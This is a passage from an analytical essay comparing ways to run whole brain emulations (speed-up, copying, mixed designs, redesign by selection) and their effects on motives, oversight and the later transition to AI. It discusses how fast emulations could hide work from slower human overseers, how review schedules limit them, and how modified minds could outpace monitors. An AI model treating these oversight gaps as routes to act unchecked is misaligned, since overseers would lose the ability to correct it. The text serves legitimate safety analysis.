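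To keep humans involved, a project could have them supervise emulations at k = 10, who would supervise others at k = 100, who would supervise the researchers at k = 1,000. Each overseer would have to check ten days of work in one day, which seems possible because reading a plan takes less time than making it. In Hanson's imagined economy, by contrast, bosses usually run faster than their subordinates. Under the project's arrangement, however, the humans would rely on summaries of summaries, and emulations at any level could hide something from their overseers.

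A more basic reason for caution, according to Mineault and colleagues, is that we may be unable to reason about simulations that run much faster than we do. People hope to understand emulations as they understand one another, by imagining themselves in the other's place. But it is much harder to guess what a friend will do after a year's thought than after a minute's, even if she is still the same friend. The researchers add that emulations would still be worth having if they were merely safer than the alternatives.

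### Speed as a setting that others can lower

An emulation's operators can slow her down or pause her without damaging her, whereas nobody can slow down a human dictator's thoughts. This is one of the best features of speed-up as an enhancement, since removing extra neurons from a mind that had come to depend on them would be much harder. Operators can limit her speed only while they control the hardware and are willing to use that control.

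Before there was an emergency, they would also need to decide when to slow her down. The table gives the subjective time she would have before various human responses.

| Human response | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reacts to an alarm in a quarter of a second | 2.5 seconds | 25 seconds | about 4 minutes |
| Someone hesitates for a minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | nearly 17 hours |
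| Daily review | 10 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |
| Weekly board meeting | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years |

A safer rule would pause her automatically until people had approved her latest work. She might run at k = 1,000 for ten minutes, about a subjective week, and then wait for review. With one review a day, she would live a week per calendar day, for an effective speed of about 7. Running her at k = 1,000,000 would still give about 7 if each review covered a subjective week. Careful human approval therefore removes nearly all the benefit of high speed. To go faster, a project would have to let some work go ahead unchecked or trust faster overseers.

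Competition would make any such rule hard to keep. Miller feared that the American and Chinese militaries would fall into a prisoner's dilemma over emulations. Both would prefer that everyone go slowly and safely, but each would gain by taking risks, whatever the other did. A treaty on speed could help if inspectors could enforce it. But if hardware and electricity use are proportional to speed, a thousand emulations at human speed use about as much of both as one at k = 1,000. Inspectors couldn't use the electricity bill to tell which was running, so they would have to look inside the computers.

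Speed limits also give power to whoever sets the speed. Human operators can reward an emulation with more running time, punish her with less, and decide which of her opinions deserve it. The research on leaders was about people like the operators, so it applies much more directly to them than to her.

If advanced AI arrives before emulations, as most respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey expected, a fast emulation would have much less of an advantage. Other machines would already be guarding networks, trading and negotiating faster than any human. Bostrom thinks mature AI would make emulations obsolete for every purpose except preserving individual minds (p. 243). AI systems could also oversee the emulation, since they could read everything she wrote as fast as she wrote it. But people would then have to trust an AI to supervise her, and many people favour emulation because they don't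 trust AI.

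## Copying, slower speeds and redesign compared with speed-up

A computer that can run one researcher at k = 1,000 could instead run a thousand copies of her at human speed. Either way, one calendar year yields 1,000 subjective years of thought. But each copy is only a year older at the end, and she can still have ordinary phone conversations with her brother. Speed-up is therefore the enhancement that best preserves the human only if it preserves her better than copying does.

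### One fast mind or a thousand copies

The copies need more storage than a single fast mind, because each soon forms her own memories. At four bytes a synapse, one emulation takes up 400 terabytes and a thousand take up 400 petabytes. But the copies don't exchange spikes, so the project can put them in different buildings and ignore the signal delays that limit a fast emulation.

Copying leads to far less value drift than speed-up. Under the steady-decay formula fitted to the fifty-year personality data, a person's traits at the scan correlate 0.98 with her traits one year later, but practically zero with her traits a thousand years later.

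Rare disasters are also easier to survive with many copies than with one fast mind. If the researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance each subjective year of turning against the project, it will probably happen at least once in 1,000 subjective years under either plan. But if one copy turns, the 999 others are still loyal and might notice, whereas a single fast mind has nobody else at her speed who could object. This assumes that the copies go wrong independently. If the emulation has a hidden fault that appears after eleven subjective months, all thousand copies will show it at about the same time.

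Copies also cope better with slow experiments. Given enough laboratories, a thousand biologists at human speed can start a thousand experiments on the same day and have the results in three weeks. A single fast biologist would still have to wait three calendar weeks for results.

### What the copies lose

Bostrom suggests (*Superintelligence*, p. 58) that fast minds are best at long series of steps that must be done in order, while groups are best at problems that can be divided up or that need many perspectives. He asks whether an office full of hacks could have written Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. A thousand copies of Proust would have had the talent, but Proust worked on the novel for more than a decade, so after a year at human speed they would probably each have written only the beginning. A single copy running at k = 1,000 could do fourteen years' work in five days.

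To put this more generally, suppose a project needs S years of thought that must happen in sequence and P years that several minds can share. With N copies at speed k,

calendar time = S/k + P/(N × k).

If a project needs 1,000 years of thought and only ten of those years must happen in sequence, one mind at a speed-up of k = 1,000 finishes in a year. A thousand copies at human speed take about eleven years, because most of them are idle during the ten sequential years.

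The copies can't pool their memories either. Bostrom thinks (p. 61) that first-generation emulations could not swap memories as files, because this would require a common format. Copies of one woman start with identical synapses, but these then change differently in each copy, and nobody knows how to add one copy's changes to another's. The copies would have to tell one another what they had learned. If each wrote a 300-word page a day, reading all thousand pages would take 20 hours. A coordinator running at k = 10 would have time to read them, but the others would have to rely on her summaries.

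A thousand copies of one emulation would cooperate better than a thousand strangers. Bostrom expects a "copy clan" with a common goal to avoid much of the waste that arises when people pursue different aims. But in the first few weeks, many of the copies would have the same ideas.

### Ending copies and crowding people out

When the year ends, the project has a thousand people to provide for, each with a year of experience the others lack. Running them all at human speed would take as much computing as the research did. At k = 0.001, they would together need about as much computing as one person at human speed, plus storage. The project could also pause them, or delete all but one.

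Employers would have reasons to delete copies much sooner. Bostrom notes (p. 168) that erasing a tired worker each evening and loading a rested one may be cheaper than letting the tired one sleep. A novelist couldn't work like that, but a trained shop assistant might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. Hanson calls a copy that ends within a working day a "spur" and estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. In Bradley and Saad's fictional case, Emma breaks a problem into parts and assigns them to copies that exist just long enough to report their solutions.

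Whether this kills anyone depends on what personal survival requires. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. A copy who believed the traveller dies might dread the end of every working day.

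Copies could also crowd other people out of work. *If Uploads Come First* warned in 1994 that cheap replication would push wages down and make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Suppose a programmer earns $50 an hour and the hardware to run a copy of her rents for $1 an hour. The copy's owner and his competitors would profit from making more copies until wages equaled hardware rents, and a human programmer probably couldn't buy food on that wage.

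Speed-up would have some of the same effect, because a programmer at k = 1,000 also offers a thousand hours of work in every hour. But copying increases the number of people as well as the amount of work. If every emulation had a vote, anyone who could afford a thousand copies would have a thousand votes. Hanson thinks weighting votes by speed could work, although it would need intrusive monitoring.

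### Groups whose members accept deletion

Shulman argues that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. People work much better at some moments than at others, so a group can save a member at her sharpest, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete it afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group can also teach thousands of copies by different methods, or alter their brain models as drugs or surgery would, then keep the best and delete the rest.

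Emulations who want to stay alive would resist all this. In an open market where wages barely cover the hardware, even a modest disadvantage would leave them unable to pay their rent. Suppose a self-sacrificing group starts as a thousandth of the population and grows 10 per cent faster than everyone else each week. After a year it is about an eighth of the population, and after two years it is 95 per cent. Copying can therefore eliminate much of the variety in human motives without changing any individual's, because most of the people with ordinary motives have gone.

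Such groups might also be more dangerous to others. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other with a surprise attack, but the attacker would lose 90 per cent of its population to retaliation. Ordinary people would never accept such losses, but a superorganism could replace its dead from saved states, so retaliation would hardly deter it.

Bostrom adds some qualifications (pp. 178–179). If the law lets owners delete unwilling workers, the owners get much of the same flexibility without volunteers, so self-sacrifice gives less of an advantage. A group copied from one person also has a narrow range of talents, though it can train some copies as accountants and others as engineers. More importantly, the argument is about an open market. In a single project with a thousand copies and a fixed budget, no rival groups are competing to replace the copies, so the project could avoid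 this kind of selection as long as it did not start deleting its less obedient researchers.

### Mixed designs

Copying and speed-up can share hardware. The table applies the formula to the project that needs ten years of sequential thought and 990 years that can be divided among copies. Every row uses enough computing power for k = 1,000.

| Arrangement | Calendar time | Subjective time for the longest-serving mind |
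|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at k = 1 | 11 years | 11 years |
| 100 copies at k = 10 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 10 copies at k = 100 | 1.1 years | 109 years |
| 1 mind at k = 1,000 | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| 1 mind at k = 1,000 for ten subjective years, then 1,000 copies at k = 1 | 1 year | 11 years |

A tenfold speed-up provides most of the benefit. It shortens the project from eleven years to two, and each researcher ages by no more than half a career. She could still talk to people outside, though only barely. If she slowed to normal speed for one hour of each subjective day, her effective speed would fall from 10 to about 7 times normal.

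Ten people at k = 100 would finish sooner. If they came from ten different scans, they could also criticise one another's ideas in a way that copies can't. But each would live through more than a century, which is outside the range of human experience.

The last arrangement looks best, but the table leaves out the time copies would need to learn about each other's work. *Em Software Engineering Bleg* describes something similar, in which emulated engineers sketch a program and then split into many temporary copies to write it. A saved copy could answer questions about the code later. But real projects rarely do all their sequential thinking at the start. After the split, one of the copies has to take up the next long line of thought, and she will have done only a thousandth of the shared work herself. She must learn the rest from reports.

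A project could instead use high speed in short bursts. A researcher who ran at k = 1,000 for one night a month would gain a subjective year each time and spend the rest of the month at normal speed with her friends. She would live about thirteen years per calendar year, and more than seventy people could share the computer by taking turns. She would still age quickly, but she would never be out of touch for more than a subjective year at a time, and her colleagues could see after every burst whether she had changed.

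### Selection among modified minds

Mennen's case for redesign, made in a 2016 post, does not require anyone to understand the brain. Engineers would make many copies of an emulation, change each at random, test them for general intelligence, and start the next round from the best. Most changes would do harm, so the method would create many damaged people. But it needs only an occasional improvement, because the engineers can copy the improved emulation and discard the others.

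There is some reason to think the brain's design can be improved. Mennen points out that people can function after losing half their brain, and that electrical stimulation can improve performance on narrow tasks. Brains therefore seem to tolerate quite large changes. Natural selection also produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it worked, although that took an enormous number of generations.

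Mennen expects this process to shift values as well, because the test measures only intelligence. Suppose each random change also moves a person's compassion up or down by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If these changes are unrelated to the test score, compassion typically ends up about one standard deviation from where it started after a hundred rounds. Now suppose that changes which raise the score tend slightly to reduce compassion, with a correlation of −0.2. The winner among a thousand variants typically scores 3.2 standard deviations above their average, so she loses about 0.065 standard deviations of compassion in each round, too little to look alarming by itself. After a hundred rounds the loss is 6.5 standard deviations, far outside the human range.

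A commenter feared that the result would be a mind that still wanted power and human company but had lost its compassion. Mennen thought the outcome needn't be so bad if selection changed only the weight of each goal, because a powerful mind might be able to satisfy most of its goals at once. That seems too hopeful about compassion in particular, since a person who cares much less about others may no longer act on that concern when it conflicts with her other goals.

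He suggested going slowly, so that the improved minds have time to find safer methods, or stopping once they are slightly more intelligent than people and can work on safe AI instead. Either plan requires everyone with the technology to show restraint, so he preferred strict regulation or a monopoly. He also worried that the volunteers would probably not be the most cautious candidates, since they would have to be willing to break thousands of copies of themselves.

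Hanson doubts that redesign would achieve much. In a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, the machine instructions left when the readable source code is lost. Even readable old software is very hard to reorganise. His opponent replied that brains consist of separate modules, and that devices that read brain signals can already bypass several of them to move a limb. Hanson answered that this one result did not show that brains are more modular than most software.

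This opacity does not prevent emulation. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that people could build an emulation by understanding only how each type of cell processes signals. They could then run a mind well without knowing how to improve it. His book allows for perhaps a thousand useful "tweaks", but no deep reorganisation. Mennen reported that when they talked, Hanson wasn't very confident that selection would fail to raise intelligence, though he did not expect it to change the emulation economy dramatically.

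Hanson's argument is strong against planned improvements but weaker against trial and error. It also supports Bostrom's worry about redesign, because engineers who can't interpret a brain can't check how a change has affected its values. Values may also be easier to change than intelligence, since cocaine alters what people want within minutes but no drug makes an ordinary physicist as intelligent as Einstein.

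### How the alternatives compare

We can ask whether a person's motives are intact when her emulation is switched on, whether they stay intact over time, and whether her actions reflect them. The table applies these three tests to different ways of using the same hardware for a year.

| Enhancement | At switch-on | Over time | In conduct | Power gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up (one mind at k = 1,000) | Intact | Uncertain after 1,000 subjective years | New temptations, and humans can't follow events | Greatest for long lines of thought |
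| Copying (1,000 at k = 1) | Intact in every copy | Little change in each copy, but competition can change which copies survive | Humans can follow each copy, though a thousand can act together | Greatest for work that people can divide |
| Mixed (100 at k = 10) | Intact | Ten subjective years each | Humans can follow with some effort | Nearly as much as speed-up on many projects |
| Redesign by selection | No guarantee | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly the greatest, or very little if Hanson is right |

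Speed-up clearly preserves motives better than redesign does, including accidental redesign through a coarser brain model. It has no such advantage over copying, which also leaves the brain model unchanged and puts much less strain on each person for the same total amount of thought. A sponsor who wants to keep one researcher as she is should choose copies at human speed, or at most ten times human speed, unless the work needs a longer line of thought. A sponsor more worried about large numbers of identical workers might prefer a few fast people.

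### Would speed-up stay the only change?

An owner may at first promise to change only an emulation's speed, but either of them could then find reasons to change more. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a discussion thread on emulation and its successors, predicts that whole brain emulations would quickly become something else. Even people who loved their emulated selves would probably edit out dementia. An employer would go further, because engineers could influence what a worker enjoys by setting the number of receptors on each cell, and an employer would prefer a worker who enjoys overtime.

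A fast researcher might have better motives for wanting changes. If she had spent two hundred years failing to solve the problem of controlling AI, she would be very tempted to improve her memory. Some supporters of emulation are counting on such improvements. According to *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a true human emulation could be very helpful by making itself more intelligent and then preventing AI from killing everyone. But the essay opposes the research, because AI developers could use partial emulations long before anyone had a whole one. It also acknowledges that an uploaded person with "fast, self-modified cognition" would be very powerful and disconnected from humanity.

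In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon calls emulation "not a stable state". If human researchers can design a general AI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so emulation leads either to AI or to a lasting halt in research. She agrees that brains look like spaghetti code, but says people could still try variations on them and copy whichever worked. Competition might also remove human values, as in Shulman's argument about superorganisms.

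Speed-up shortens the calendar time until this next step. If designing an advanced AI takes thirty years of research, of which 1 per cent is waiting, a team at k = 1,000 finishes in about four months, and governments that expected decades to prepare would have only that long.

Bostrom calls the step from emulation to AI a second transition (pp. 243–244). If emulations come first, people must survive their arrival and then the arrival of AI as well. Let a be the risk of catastrophe from emulation, and b the risk from AI if people survive the first stage. The total is then

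risk with emulation first = a + (1 − a) × b.

Suppose emulation carries a 10 per cent risk and AI without emulation carries a 20 per cent risk. Developing emulation first is then safer only if it reduces the later risk from AI to below about 11 per cent. If AI without emulation carries a 50 per cent risk, reducing it to below about 44 per cent is enough. This is why Bostrom thinks developing emulation first should appeal mainly to pessimists about AI. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

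Fast emulations might reduce the second risk considerably. Salamon notes that the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb, a lead that emulations running at k = 1,000 would experience as four thousand years. Emulations could also study an AI closely at every stage of its training, because ordinary computers would seem slower to them. She concludes that emulation probably improves our chances, though she is less sure that anyone could make it arrive first.

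Mennen makes a similar point about redesign. Testing whether a modified mind is better at difficult research takes a long time, because the mind has to do difficult research. Unmodified emulations running at the same speed could watch the whole process and stop it. This is a good reply while the modified minds are only slightly better, but the overseers would lose their advantage if a modified mind became much more intelligent than them, or if a finished AI ran as fast as they did.

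They would also need to stop others from going ahead. Shulman suggests that states that distrust one another could form joint inspection teams from emulations loyal to each side. Regularly resetting the inspectors would keep them from carrying secrets home. He admits that the same methods could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

Without such an agreement, one careful team's patience may not matter much. Suppose twenty teams each have a 5 per cent chance per subjective century of altering themselves recklessly or building an unsafe AI. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so in a century is 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single team with no rivals. At k = 1,000, a subjective century takes about five weeks of real time.
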